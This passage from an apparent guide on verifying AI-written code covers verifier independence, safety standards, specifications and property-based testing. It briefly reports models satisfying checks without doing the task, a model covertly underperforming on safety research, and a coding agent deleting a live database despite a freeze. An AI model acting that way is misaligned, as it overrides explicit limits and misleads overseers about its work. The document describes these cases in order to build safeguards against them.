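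*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example of how shared errors affect voting. On questions that models got wrong, an average of 87% of the failing models chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

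These percentages probably overstate the problem for code. Two models that each guess a wrong answer to a four-option question will agree by chance a third of the time, but a program can produce many different wrong outputs. It is also unclear whether stronger models make more independent checkers. In the programming experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, which is roughly the opposite of the question-answering result. The two studies measured different things on different tasks, so both results could be right.

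### Changing the method of checking

Changing the prompt, language or model leaves the same problem of working out the right behaviour from a description. Littlewood and Miller's formula suggests choosing a method for which different things are hard. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000), Littlewood, Popov and colleagues applied the same mathematics to checks, with θ as the chance that a method misses a particular fault. Using one method twice misses a share E[θ²] of faults, while using methods A and B once each misses E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

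They illustrated this with an experiment on railway signalling software. Twenty-seven students looked for faults by reading the code and 36 by testing it, in two programs with eight planted faults each. On average, a reader missed 42.6% of the faults and a tester 48.3%. From the results for each fault, the researchers calculated that two readers would miss 24.4%, two testers 30.6%, and one of each 18.9%. Adding a tester to a reader was therefore better than adding a second reader, although testers were worse on their own. The mixed pair would have missed 20.6% if the two methods failed independently, but it did slightly better because they missed different faults. Readers missed 70% of the faults that involved one kind of route label and testers missed 29%, while readers missed 33% of the other faults and testers 55%.

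The experiment was small, used students and planted faults, and found negative covariance in only one of the two programs. One of the methods was code reading, so the result does not show that two automated methods would complement each other equally well. Still, it supports adding a different kind of check more strongly than the voting experiments support adding another model.

For the bill splitter, a second model that calculates how to split 101 cents may well also get 35, 33 and 33. A check that only compares the largest share with the smallest does not calculate the shares, so it rejects that output even if the check's author would have split the bill wrongly. But an author who misread the rule that shares may differ by at most one cent could write a check that accepts the same mistake.

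## How can a verifier be kept independent of the generator?

A designer can separate a verifier from the generator in four respects: the information it is based on, the method it uses, the person or model that writes it, and the authority to change or overrule it. One kind of independence doesn't guarantee the others. If another company's model writes the tests after reading the generator's code, the tests have an independent author but are still based on information from the generator. A proof checker may use an independent method, but it lacks independent authority if the generator can switch it off.

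### Information, method, author and authority

*Independence of information* means that whoever writes the verifier works from the requirement and has not seen the code. For the bill splitter, the test writer would get the three rules about shares, plus the function's name and the form of its inputs and outputs, which the tests need in order to run. The test writer would not see the line of code that gives all the leftover cents to the first diner, so they could not be led by it to treat 35 as the right answer for 101 cents.

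*Independence of method* means using a check that works differently, rather than getting a second opinion. A *fuzzer*, for example, runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Neither a fuzzer nor a proof checker has to work out how to split a bill, so neither can repeat the generator's mistake. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that such tools are independent but limited in coverage. For example, the faulty bill splitter never crashes, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would pass it.

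*Independence of author* means that a different person or model writes the verifier. Models from different companies often fail together, as the previous section described, and Ghanem suggests some reasons. Vendors train on much of the same public code, sometimes build on the same base model, and evaluate their models on the same benchmarks. Ghanem therefore treats independence as a property of a particular generator and verifier, which a team has to measure. The measure is a ratio:

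ρ = (share of the generator's own faults that the verifier misses) / (share of independently planted faults that it misses)

If a verifier misses 40% of the generator's faults but only 20% of faults that other people planted, ρ, the ratio of the two miss rates, is 2. A value of 1 indicates independence, and a value below 1 means that the verifier is better at catching this generator's faults than the planted ones. A high ratio doesn't prove that the verifier and generator share blind spots, because the generator's faults may simply be subtler than the planted ones. For approval, the 40% matters most, since it is the false-accept rate on the code that the team receives. The cause of the high ratio matters more for choosing a remedy, because another model might help with shared blind spots, while subtle faults call for stronger tests.

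Human reviewers can also lose their independence from the machine. Ghanem points out that a reviewer who reads a model's verdict first may adopt its assumptions, and cites research in which people relied on a machine less when they had to form their own judgement before seeing its answer. An approver could apply this by writing down what a change should do before reading the agent's summary.

*Independence of authority* means the generator cannot edit, skip or waive the check. This matters because models sometimes satisfy a check without doing the task. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) also found that one of OpenAI's models did worse work on some tasks without saying so. Telling the generator to leave the tests alone is a weak safeguard. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit freeze on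 changes. The vendor responded by separating development from live data, improving recovery, and adding a mode that lets the agent plan but not act.

### What happens when the test writer has seen the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much independence of information helps. They used five models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) on tasks from three benchmarks that include reference solutions and tests. HumanEval+ and MBPP contain short Python exercises, and BigCodeBench has harder tasks that use software libraries.

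Each model wrote ten programs per task. The researchers discarded programs that were correct, crashed, or failed more than half of the reference tests. When several faulty programs remained for a task, the researchers kept the one that failed the fewest tests. Every program in the experiment was therefore wrong, usually in a way that was hard to detect.

The models then wrote tests for these programs. They could repair tests that did not compile, but could not change a test to make the program pass. A test counted as catching a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution, so a test that expected a wrong answer did not count.

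One set-up imitated an ordinary session with a coding agent. The conversation contained the task, the faulty program as the model's own earlier reply, and then a request for tests. The resulting tests caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when the model started a new session with only the task description. All five models did better without the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

Adding the description to the code hardly helped. Tests based on both caught only 2 points more faults than tests based on the code alone, which was not a statistically significant difference, and 13 points fewer than tests based on the description alone. The models seem to rely mainly on the code when they have it.

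Different prompting did not fix this. Asking the model to summarise the code first, to reason step by step, or to question and correct its own tests gave results 13 to 16 points worse than a plain request with only the description. On MBPP, even deliberately weakened descriptions did about 11 to 14 points better than the original description plus the code.

The usual statistics would not have revealed the problem. *Line coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, averaged between 95% and 99% for every model in both main set-ups. The number of tests did not explain the difference either, since Claude Haiku 4.5 caught more faults with the 4,374 tests it wrote from the description alone than with the 7,789 it wrote when asked to question its own work.

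Tests based on the description alone caught the most faults, probably because their expected outputs were more often correct. They were often the least likely to use an input on which the faulty program went wrong. The other tests appear to have used such inputs more often but expected the wrong output. This is an inference, because Konstantinou and colleagues did not directly measure the accuracy of the expected outputs.

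The experiment used small models, short tasks and faults chosen to be hard to find, so 14% and 25% are not estimates of what tests catch in everyday work. It also included no correct programs, so it did not measure how often each kind of test would reject good code. Still, models from four companies all did worse after seeing the code, which is a good reason to hide it from the test writer.

But hiding the code was far from enough, since tests written from the description alone still missed three quarters of these faults. Even if every correct program passed them, a pass would multiply the odds that a program is correct by only about 1.3 (1/0.75), compared with about 1.2 (1/0.86) for tests from the ordinary session.

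### How safety engineering made independence a rule

Safety engineers had reasons to separate developers from checkers long before AI wrote code. An annex to IEEE 1012, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard for verification and validation, defines three kinds of independence. One is *technical independence*, which the 2004 edition describes as using checkers who did not develop the software and who form their own understanding of the problem (IEEE, 2005). These checkers also use their own test tools. If they share a tool with the developers, they must first check it for errors that could hide errors in the software, unless it is an off-the-shelf tool with a long record of use.

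Under *managerial independence*, a separate organisation decides what to check and how, and can report its findings without the developers' permission. Under *financial independence*, the developers do not control the budget, so they cannot stop a check by diverting its money. For an automated verifier, the closest equivalent to a budget is computing time, which a generator would partly control if it could shorten the test run.

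IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition of the standard. NASA's *SWE-141*, a requirement in the agency's software engineering handbook, uses the same three kinds of independence. It makes independent verification compulsory for human spaceflight, projects costing more than $1 billion, and certain other missions. The checking organisation cannot be part of a company associated with the developer.

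Aviation ties independence to the harm that a failure could do. DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, sets objectives for each level of risk, and some of them must be met "with independence", which means that someone other than an item's developer verifies it. Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools for avionics, gives these counts:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
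|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |

In DO-178C, Level B has seven more objectives than Level C, and 13 more of its objectives require independence. Level A adds only two objectives to Level B, but 12 more require independence. The higher levels therefore mostly add requirements that someone else do the checking, rather than new kinds of checks. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) sets out the standard's implicit reasoning for the US aviation regulator. At Level B, for example, independent checks must show that the source code and the finished program comply with the detailed requirements.

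Holloway and Graydon also found that the standard often gives no reasons for its objectives. The committee that wrote it had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but not on why. DO-178C therefore shows what experienced engineers consider prudent, but provides little evidence of how many faults independence prevents.

The standard's rule on tools is especially relevant to unread code. Rapita Systems explains that if a tool replaces a manual process and nobody reviews its output, the team needs evidence that the tool does not introduce errors or fail to detect them. Gathering this evidence is called *tool qualification*, and it is meant to provide at least as much confidence as the process the tool replaces.

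Holloway and Graydon quote three criteria that help determine how strictly a tool must be qualified. One covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software and could contain an error. Another covers verification tools that could miss an error and whose results justify dropping some other check or development step. The last covers tools that could miss an error but whose results do not justify dropping anything else. In *AMC 20-115D* (2017), EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, accepts DO-178C and its companion document on tools, DO-330, as one way, but not the only way, to comply with its rules.

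By analogy, an AI coding agent is a tool that could insert an error. Qualifying it would presumably be hard, because its output varies between runs and its vendor can replace the model. The alternative is to verify everything it produces. The verifier's results then become the justification for not having people read the code, so a team also needs evidence that the verifier works. The team could list the faults the verifier should catch and run it on code known to contain them, using the same installation that will check real changes.

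Someone other than the verifier's author should choose those faults. *FTP1041* (2024), an informational paper from a users' group called the Forum for Aeronautical Software, similarly advises that the developers of a tool at the two strictest qualification levels should not write its test cases.

### Building the separation into a workflow

The order of work is the easiest thing to change. A person settles the requirement, a test writer turns it into tests, and the team stores those tests before the generator starts. Running the tests at this point is also useful, because a test that passes before the new code exists cannot show whether the new behaviour works. Tests for existing code can still be independent if their writer has no access to that code.

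A language model's *context* is the text available to it as it works, including the conversation and any files it has opened. A model asked to write tests in the generator's session therefore has the generator's code and explanations in its context. The test writer needs a fresh session in a workspace where it cannot open the code, and it should not receive a handover note from the generator. In experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, summarising the code before writing tests worked no better than writing them from the code itself.

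A *held-out test* is one that the generator cannot see while it works. Suppose the generator sees tests that split 100 and 101 cents among three diners, and the team holds out a test that splits 103 cents among four. The correct shares are 26, 26, 26 and 25. A program that can hand out at most two leftover cents would pass both visible tests and fail the held-out one. If a generator's code regularly passes visible tests but fails held-out ones, the generator is fitting its code to the examples instead of the requirement.

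Held-out tests become less independent as the agent learns from their results. If a message gives the agent the expected values, it can use them on the next attempt, and the test is no longer held out. Reporting only a pass or fail reveals less, but repeated attempts still give the agent information. It is safer to run the held-out tests once, when the agent says it has finished, and to replace any whose details it has seen.

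Visible tests need protection too. The system that runs them should use a copy that the generator cannot write to, and ignore any versions submitted with the code. Everything else that affects the result needs the same protection, such as the list of tests to run, the scripts that start them, time limits and pass marks.

Separate permissions enforce these boundaries. The generator's account can propose code and read the results it is meant to see, but cannot merge changes, alter required checks or waive failures. The test writer's account does not need permission to edit the code. Only the person responsible for sign-off should be able to waive a failure.

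Some tests will still have to change, either because the requirement has changed or because the test was wrong. In the study of revived old software, for example, most of the test defects caused correct work to fail. If an agent could never challenge a test, it would sometimes have to break correct code to pass. An agent can instead propose a correction to the test and explain why it is needed, separately from the code change, for a person to read in full.

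The team should log every change to a check, including deleted tests, looser pass marks, skipped tests and waivers. Each entry should record what changed and why, who or what asked for it, who approved it, and which code change was waiting for the result. An approver who doesn't read the code can then see whether it passed the original checks or passed only after someone weakened them. The second case deserves a closer look, though the weakening may turn out to be justified.

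### When tests should draw on the code

Keeping the code from the test writer makes some bugs harder to find. Suppose the bill splitter switches to a faster routine for groups of more than 50 diners, and that routine has a bug. The requirement doesn't mention 50, so someone working from it has no reason to try a group of 51. A tester who had read the code would probably try it.

Organisational separation has a similar drawback. IEEE says that checkers inside the development organisation may share the developers' assumptions, but that their knowledge of the system can sometimes outweigh the loss of objectivity. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the US Air Force found that the further checkers were from the developers, the longer their findings took to arrive. Automated checks shorten this delay, but a dispute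 about what a requirement means still has to wait for someone who can settle it.

One way to limit this drawback is to use the code to choose the inputs and the requirement to determine the answers. A session that has read the code could list inputs near the code's thresholds and special cases, such as 50 and 51 diners. A person or a fresh session without access to the code would then work out the expected shares. Konstantinou and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but their results suggest it could work, because seeing the code often helped models reach a fault but made them worse at recognising it.

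Tests informed by the code are most useful when the independent tests leave parts of the program unrun, or when the code has special cases that the requirement doesn't mention. They also make sense after a rewrite for speed, which can introduce faults even though the requirement stays the same. A short function with no special cases may not need them.

The team should add these tests after the independent ones are in place, and keep the two sets separate. That way, nobody can replace an independent test with one that only confirms what the code already does, and the approver can see which passes came from tests whose expected answers were not derived from the code.

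## How does a reviewer state what the code must do?

An independent test writer can work from the requirement only if it is precise enough to test. Suppose the bill splitter must now divide a bill by *weight*, so that a diner who ate twice as much as another pays about twice as much. The function takes a bill in whole cents and a whole-number weight for each payer, and returns the whole number of cents each one owes. A payer's *exact share* is the bill times that payer's weight, divided by the sum of all the weights.

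The obvious program rounds each exact share to the nearest cent. With 100 cents and three equal payers, each exact share is 33⅓ cents, so the program returns 33, 33 and 33, one cent short of the total. A *sum rule*, that the parts must sum to the total, rejects this result but accepts 100, 0 and 0. A *closeness rule*, that each part must be within one cent of its exact share, rejects 100, 0 and 0. The two rules accept 34, 33 and 33 in any order, so they don't determine who pays the extra cent.

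Leaving open who pays the extra cent may be fine if nobody minds, but it causes trouble if the restaurant's till and a diner's phone both calculate the shares and charge the cent to different people. Network standards have similar gaps. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) used language models to find situations that six protocol standards did not cover, then tested two independently built implementations, which behaved differently in 60 cases. In 32 of these, their actions conflicted, for example when one accepted a message that the other rejected.

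A coding agent may fill such a gap without mentioning it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. A typical model writes code that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, but the user may have wanted to drop every number that appears more than once, which leaves 1, 3, 4.

### Checking an answer without knowing it

The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of knowing the right output for a given input. A person can work out a few bills by hand, but not the thousands that a testing tool can generate. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues observe in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010) that for most programs, finding the right output for every input by other means is infeasible. There are several ways to check an output without knowing the answer in advance.

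A *precondition* is a condition that the input must meet. For the bill splitter, the bill and the weights must not be negative, and at least one weight must be above zero. A *postcondition* is a condition that the output must meet whenever the input meets the precondition. The sum and closeness rules are postconditions, and a test can apply them to any valid bill. The checker can test the closeness rule without fractions, which avoids rounding errors. It multiplies the part by the total weight and the bill by the payer's weight, then compares the difference between the two products with the total weight.

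An *invariant* is a condition that stays true while a program runs. Suppose the splitter rounds every share down and then hands out the leftover cents one at a time. The cents already assigned plus the cents left over must always equal the bill. If a cent disappears, checking this total after each step shows where. Invariants are especially useful for data that many functions change, such as a shared tab, where the diners' debts must always add up to the unpaid amount. Lahiri notes that one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions, which leaves people much less to review.

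A *metamorphic relation* states how a program's outputs for related inputs should compare. Doubling every weight should leave the shares unchanged, and adding a payer with weight zero to the end of the list should not change anyone else's share. The test runs the program on both inputs and compares the results, so it does not require the correct output for either. But a program that always charges everything to the first payer would satisfy both relations.

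A relation can seem obvious and still conflict with a sensible rule. One such relation is that adding a cent to the bill never reduces anyone's share. It can fail when the leftover cents go to the payers whose exact shares lost the most when rounded down. With weights of 3, 3 and 1, a bill of 10 cents gives exact shares of about 4.29, 4.29 and 1.43, so the one leftover cent goes to the third payer, who pays 2 cents. A bill of 11 cents gives about 4.71, 4.71 and 1.57, so the two leftover cents go to the other payers and the third pays only 1. American officials met the same problem in the 1880s, when they calculated that Alabama would get eight seats in a House of 299 members but seven in a House of 300. A reviewer has to choose between the relation and this way of handing out cents.

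Finally, a test can compare the program with a *reference implementation*, a trusted program for the same task. This could be a slow, simple version or the version in use before a rewrite. The comparison will miss any mistake that the two programs share. It can also reject correct code where the specification leaves a choice, such as who pays the extra cent.

### Why checking can be easier than computing

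Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, developed a theory of checkers that check one output at a time. As Mori and Itoh define it, a *program checker* may run the program on other inputs when checking an output. With high probability, it must accept the output if the program is correct and reject the output if that output is wrong for the given input. A pass therefore justifies confidence in that one output, but the program may still be wrong on other inputs.

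Blum and Kannan also required the checker's own running time, not counting its calls to the program, to grow more slowly than the program's as inputs get larger. The checker therefore has to use a different method instead of computing the answer again, perhaps with the same mistake. A checker for the sum and closeness rules would not qualify, because it does about as much arithmetic per payer as the program does. It is still useful because it doesn't have to assign the leftover cents.

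One early checker dealt with graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one produces the other. When a program reports that two graphs are isomorphic, it can return the relabelling as evidence. When it reports that they are not, the checker picks one of the two at random, scrambles its labels, and runs the program on the scrambled graph and the first graph. A correct program will report that these are isomorphic exactly when the checker picked the first graph. But if the original graphs were isomorphic, the scrambled graph doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so the program's answer matches the pick half the time. If the checker repeats the test 20 times, the chance that a wrong answer passes every time is about one in a million.

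A *certifying algorithm* returns evidence, called a *witness*, with every answer. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 such algorithms. One finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6. It is easy to check that 6 divides both numbers, but 3 does too, so this doesn't show that 6 is the greatest. An extended version of Euclid's ancient algorithm therefore also returns two whole numbers, here −1 and 3, for which

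−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides −1 × 84 + 3 × 30, which equals 6, so it cannot be larger than 6. The checker needs only a few multiplications and divisions. Its user has to understand this argument, but not how the program found −1 and 3. A faulty program that returned 3 as the greatest common divisor could not supply a valid witness, because adding multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6.

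Mehlhorn and his colleague Näher adopted this approach after a bug report in 1993. Their software library, LEDA, included a function that decided whether a graph could be drawn without any lines crossing. A researcher sent them a graph for which the function had returned "no", together with a drawing of it that had no crossings. It took them days to find the bug. They then changed the function to return evidence with each answer, either a layout without crossings or a part of the graph that makes such a layout impossible.

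*Program Correctness through Self-Certification* explains that the form of a witness depends only on the specification, so one checker can serve every program for the same task. Even if agents rewrite the code often, the team can examine the checker once and keep it. The checker can also run on every answer in real use, so the approver doesn't have to predict which inputs will occur. However, rejecting a wrong answer doesn't give the user a right one, and the checker doesn't catch other faults, such as a program that is too slow or deletes a file.

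For many tasks, no quick check is known. Suppose a program searches for true-or-false values of a logical formula's variables that make the formula true. If it finds them, anyone can check the result quickly. If it reports that none exist, it can supply a step-by-step proof, but the proof may not be reasonably short. Similarly, the length of a delivery route through 50 towns is easy to check, but there is no known general way to give short evidence that no shorter route exists. McConnell and colleagues show that any deterministic program can in principle produce witnesses without becoming much slower, but their construction requires a proof that the program is correct, which an approver usually lacks.

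### Testing a specification before relying on it

A specification that is too strict causes false rejects, and one that is too weak causes false accepts. Lahiri describes a way to look for both problems before any code exists. The reviewer collects inputs with known correct outputs and confirms that the specification accepts them. The reviewer then changes the outputs to resemble mistakes that people or models actually make, and confirms that the specification rejects them. The next table does this for three payers with equal weights. The closeness rule appears twice because "within one cent" could mean "at most one cent away" or "less than one cent away".

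| Bill | Shares | Right? | Sum rule only | Sum rule, at most one cent away | Sum rule, less than one cent away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34, 33, 33 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 100 | 33, 33, 33 | No | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| 100 | 100, 0, 0 | No | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 99 | 34, 33, 32 | No | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

The wording of the last row matters. If three people split a 99-cent bill equally, each should pay 33 cents, but "at most one cent" would allow 34, 33 and 32. It would also allow the program to charge a cent to someone whose weight is zero. "Less than one cent" prevents both mistakes and still leaves at least one acceptable split for every valid bill.

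The reviewer can also look for a trivial program that satisfies the specification, such as one that always returns zero, an empty list or its own input. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements two lists share, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. An empty list always satisfies these conditions. The experts had missed that the result must also include every shared element. A sample sorting test in Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* checks only that each element is no larger than the next, so a function that always returned an empty list would also pass.

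The opposite problem is a precondition that excludes every realistic input, because the program then satisfies the specification whatever it does. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) tested specifications from Houdini, a tool that predates language models. Of those that had a postcondition and passed a proof tool, 90.7% had a precondition that rejected every valid input the researchers tried. Trying a few ordinary inputs would have exposed this.

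Models can help write the examples and near-misses. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025), GPT-5 produced 14 cases that disagreed with the researchers' own specifications, and 13 of them were examples that a specification was supposed to reject. Nine came from one requirement, "A professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, as many of the researchers' students do. So when a model's examples contradict a specification, the requirement itself may be ambiguous.

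### How good are the specifications that models write?

Models also write whole specifications, and findings from 2026 differ widely on how good these are. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, asked five models to write postconditions for 420 functions from open-source projects. A set of postconditions counted as correct if the original code never violated it during testing, and as complete if it also rejected every one of about two dozen deliberately faulty versions. On a single attempt, 48% of GPT-5's sets were correct and 26% were complete, compared with 63% and 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brief instructions on the specification language raised Claude's share of correct sets to 81%, but its share of complete sets only to 28%.

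The researchers examined 50 faulty versions that correct postconditions had failed to reject. In 78% of these cases, the postconditions constrained the return value too loosely, often checking only its type, a rough range or a few special cases. A similarly weak postcondition for the bill splitter would require only that no share is negative.

Small programs with good tests give much better results. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) had models write specifications for 110 short programs with tests, and let them revise the specifications after failures. In 96.4% of cases, the final specification was logically equivalent to an expert's. Three of the other four left out a restriction on the input. The fourth required a search to return the first match, as the program happened to do, although the requirement allowed any match. Adding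 tests that were supposed to fail exposed all four problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 then corrected them.

Passing a proof tool is weaker evidence, because code can satisfy a specification that requires almost nothing. Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 specifications that a proof tool had accepted and found that 22.7% had no postcondition. Only 35.6% both held on at least three quarters of the valid executions and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong outputs. These specifications came from six language models, some of them old, and two tools that predate such models, so the figures don't describe current agents.

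The same paper also tested newer agents. OpenAI's Codex, running a GPT-6.1 model, wrote specifications that met this standard and passed the proof tool for 60% of the tasks in one benchmark and 25% in a harder one. When the agent could see scores showing which part of its specification was too strict or too weak, the figures rose to 75% and 41% on examples it had not seen. Claude Code's gains were smaller, and fewer of its specifications passed the proof tool, presumably because stronger claims are harder to prove.

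Specifications written by people can be unreliable too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark with 161 human-written specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The audit found 80 of them arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 48 cases the mistake was in translating the requirement into Lean, such as writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". With the bill splitter, this could turn "if the weights are valid, the shares add up" into "the weights are valid and the shares add up", which no program can satisfy when someone enters invalid weights. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote valid specifications for 157 of the 161 tasks in its best single run, although the agents themselves judged validity and the researchers inspected Claude's work.

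Results on Stanford's *VeriBench* were far less favourable. Codex and Claude Code translated Python programs into Lean files that always compiled, but an AI judge estimated that their theorems covered only about 10% of the claims in the reference versions. These results conflict less with CLEVER's than they appear to, because the two benchmarks measured different things. In CLEVER, the task was to write one specification of a small function from a description in words, and the audit counted any defensible reading as valid. In VeriBench, the agent started from code and was scored on how many of a particular set of claims it recovered. A team can't use either percentage to predict how often its own agent's specifications will be right.

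Models can write worse specifications when they see faulty code, much as they write worse tests. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models the requirements for small C programs along with code that might be wrong. Some of the specifications were too weak to reveal the bug, and others described the faulty behaviour as if it were required. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve this, even when the model had to reason about the requirement before it saw the code. Postconditions, like tests, should therefore be written before the code.

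### Helping people confirm what they want

Someone still has to confirm that a specification matches what people want. Judging a concrete example is easier than reading a formal condition, so a tool called TiCoder asks users to judge examples. According to Lahiri, one of its developers, TiCoder generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It shows the user one such input with a proposed output and asks whether the output is right. It then discards the programs that conflict with the answer and keeps the approved examples as tests.

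For the bill splitter, such a tool might prompt the user to say whether three equal payers should split 100 cents as 34, 33 and 33. If it doesn't matter who pays the extra cent, the user can instead answer that the behaviour is undefined. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, so the gain may differ in everyday work.

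TiCoder produces no question about a wrong assumption that all the programs share. *DevIntent* (2026) removed requirements from programming tasks and checked whether models' code still met them. One task originally asked for a list to be sorted in ascending order if the sum of its first and last elements was odd, and in descending order if it was even. When that rule was removed, none of the model's five programs implemented it. Comparing those programs would probably not have revealed the missing rule, so users should also see a few ordinary examples on which the programs agree.

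## When is a test suite strong enough to approve on?

Once people have confirmed the specification, someone has to turn it into tests. A test reveals a fault only if its input makes the program produce a wrong output and its oracle, the check on that output, detects the error. An approver who relies on a test suite therefore needs to know where its inputs and expected outputs come from, and what kinds of fault it would miss.

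The bill splitter from the previous section, which divides a bill in proportion to the payers' weights, can serve as the program under test. Here is a correct version in Python:

```python
def split(bill, weights):
    total = sum(weights)
    shares = [bill * w // total for w in weights]
    left = bill - sum(shares)
    for i, w in enumerate(weights):
        if left > 0 and bill * w % total > 0:
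            shares[i] += 1
            left -= 1
    return shares
```

The function rounds every share down (`//` divides and drops the fraction). It then hands out the leftover cents, one each, to the first payers whose exact share was not a whole number of cents (`%` gives the remainder of a division).

### Examples and properties

The oracle for a hand-written example is the person who worked out the answer. Two examples might be:

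```python
def test_examples():
    assert sorted(split(100, [1, 1, 1])) == [33, 33, 34]
    assert split(90, [2, 1]) == [60, 30]
```

The first example sorts the shares because the specification doesn't say who pays the extra cent. Examples are easy to read, and an approver can check these two with mental arithmetic. But whoever writes the examples has to think of every input that might cause trouble.

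A *property-based test* states a rule for all valid inputs and tries it on many generated ones. The idea became popular in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the language Haskell. Python's main equivalent is Hypothesis, and a test for the splitter takes a few lines:

```python
@given(bill=st.integers(0, 100_000),
       weights=st.lists(st.integers(0, 10), min_size=1, max_size=8).filter(any))
def test_split(bill, weights):
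    shares, total = split(bill, weights), sum(weights)
    assert len(shares) == len(weights)
    assert sum(shares) == bill
    for share, w in zip(shares, weights):
        assert abs(share * total - bill * w) < total
```

The first two lines define the inputs as a bill of up to 100,000 cents and one to eight weights from 0 to 10, not all zero. The assertions require one share per payer, then apply the sum rule and the closeness rule. Hypothesis normally tries 100 inputs each time the test runs.

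Suppose the generator had left out the remainder check and given the leftover cents to the first payers in the list. Hypothesis might find this bug with a bill of 73,218 cents and weights of 0, 7, 3, 9 and 2, which is hard to interpret. It then *shrinks* the failing input, trying simpler versions for as long as the test still fails. Here it can get down to a bill of 1 cent and weights of 0, 1 and 1, for which the faulty program returns 1, 0 and 0, so the person who should pay nothing pays the whole bill. Shrinking can also reveal a threshold. *Property-based testing in Python* (de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of an addition function that goes wrong when its first number exceeds 10,000, for which Hypothesis reports the failing input as 10,001 and 1.

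The inputs come from a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, or *seed*. Using a new seed for each run tests new inputs but makes results vary between runs. If a bug affects one input in 200, a run of 100 random inputs will miss it about 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰). An agent could then get a pass by rerunning a failed test without fixing anything. The team should record the seed and keep every failing input as a permanent example.

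The description of the inputs matters as much as the rule. The test above never tries more than eight payers, so it would miss a bug in a special routine for groups of more than 50, however many times it ran. Developers seem to find describing inputs difficult. De Oliveira and colleagues examined 213 questions about Hypothesis on the programming forum Stack Overflow and found that the largest group, about 37%, was about generating inputs.

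People also disagree about who should write the properties. Khachaturov argues in a Cambridge lecture, *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools* (2026), that humans should, because AI is poor at the abstract thinking involved. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe et al., 2025) offers some evidence against this. An agent running Claude Opus 4.1 read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, proposed properties, tested them, and produced 984 reports of apparent bugs. The researchers set aside the fifth of the reports that the model had scored lowest and reviewed 50 of the rest at random. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% worth reporting to the maintainers. Of the 21 reports with the highest score, 18 were valid.

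One of the bugs was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a function that should never return negative random numbers sometimes did. Maintainers accepted fixes for that bug and two others. But many of the remaining reports were wrong, sometimes because the agent had misunderstood what the code was for. For instance, it expected an object called LookupDict to behave like a Python dictionary, although a maintainer had already explained that it wasn't meant to. An agent can evidently propose useful properties, but a person should confirm them before they are used to decide whether code passes.

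### Crashes and whole-program scenarios

A fuzzer usually needs no specification beyond the rule that the program must not crash. Fuzzers such as AFL++ start from a few sample inputs, alter them at random, keep the ones that reach new parts of the code, and alter those again. Developers often add a detector that stops the program as soon as it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Without one, the program might carry on with corrupted data and appear to be fine.

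Fuzzing is especially useful for *parsers*, the code that turns a file or message into structured data, because parsers have to handle any input they receive. Khachaturov warns that AI-written parsers tend to assume well-formed input, and advises against deploying one that nobody has fuzzed. For the splitter, fuzzing would soon show that weights of 0 and 0 cause a division by zero. The specification excludes that input, so this isn't a bug in the function, but someone should check what the surrounding app does when a user enters it.

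An *end-to-end scenario* runs the whole program as a user would. A test might open a tab for three diners, enter a bill, ask each diner to pay, and check the amounts on their phones. The oracle is a person's description of what should appear. Such a test can catch faults between components that no test of `split` alone could find, such as a payment screen that treats 34 cents as 34 dollars. These tests are usually slow and cover few inputs, so they can't replace the other kinds of tests.

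### Matching an older program exactly

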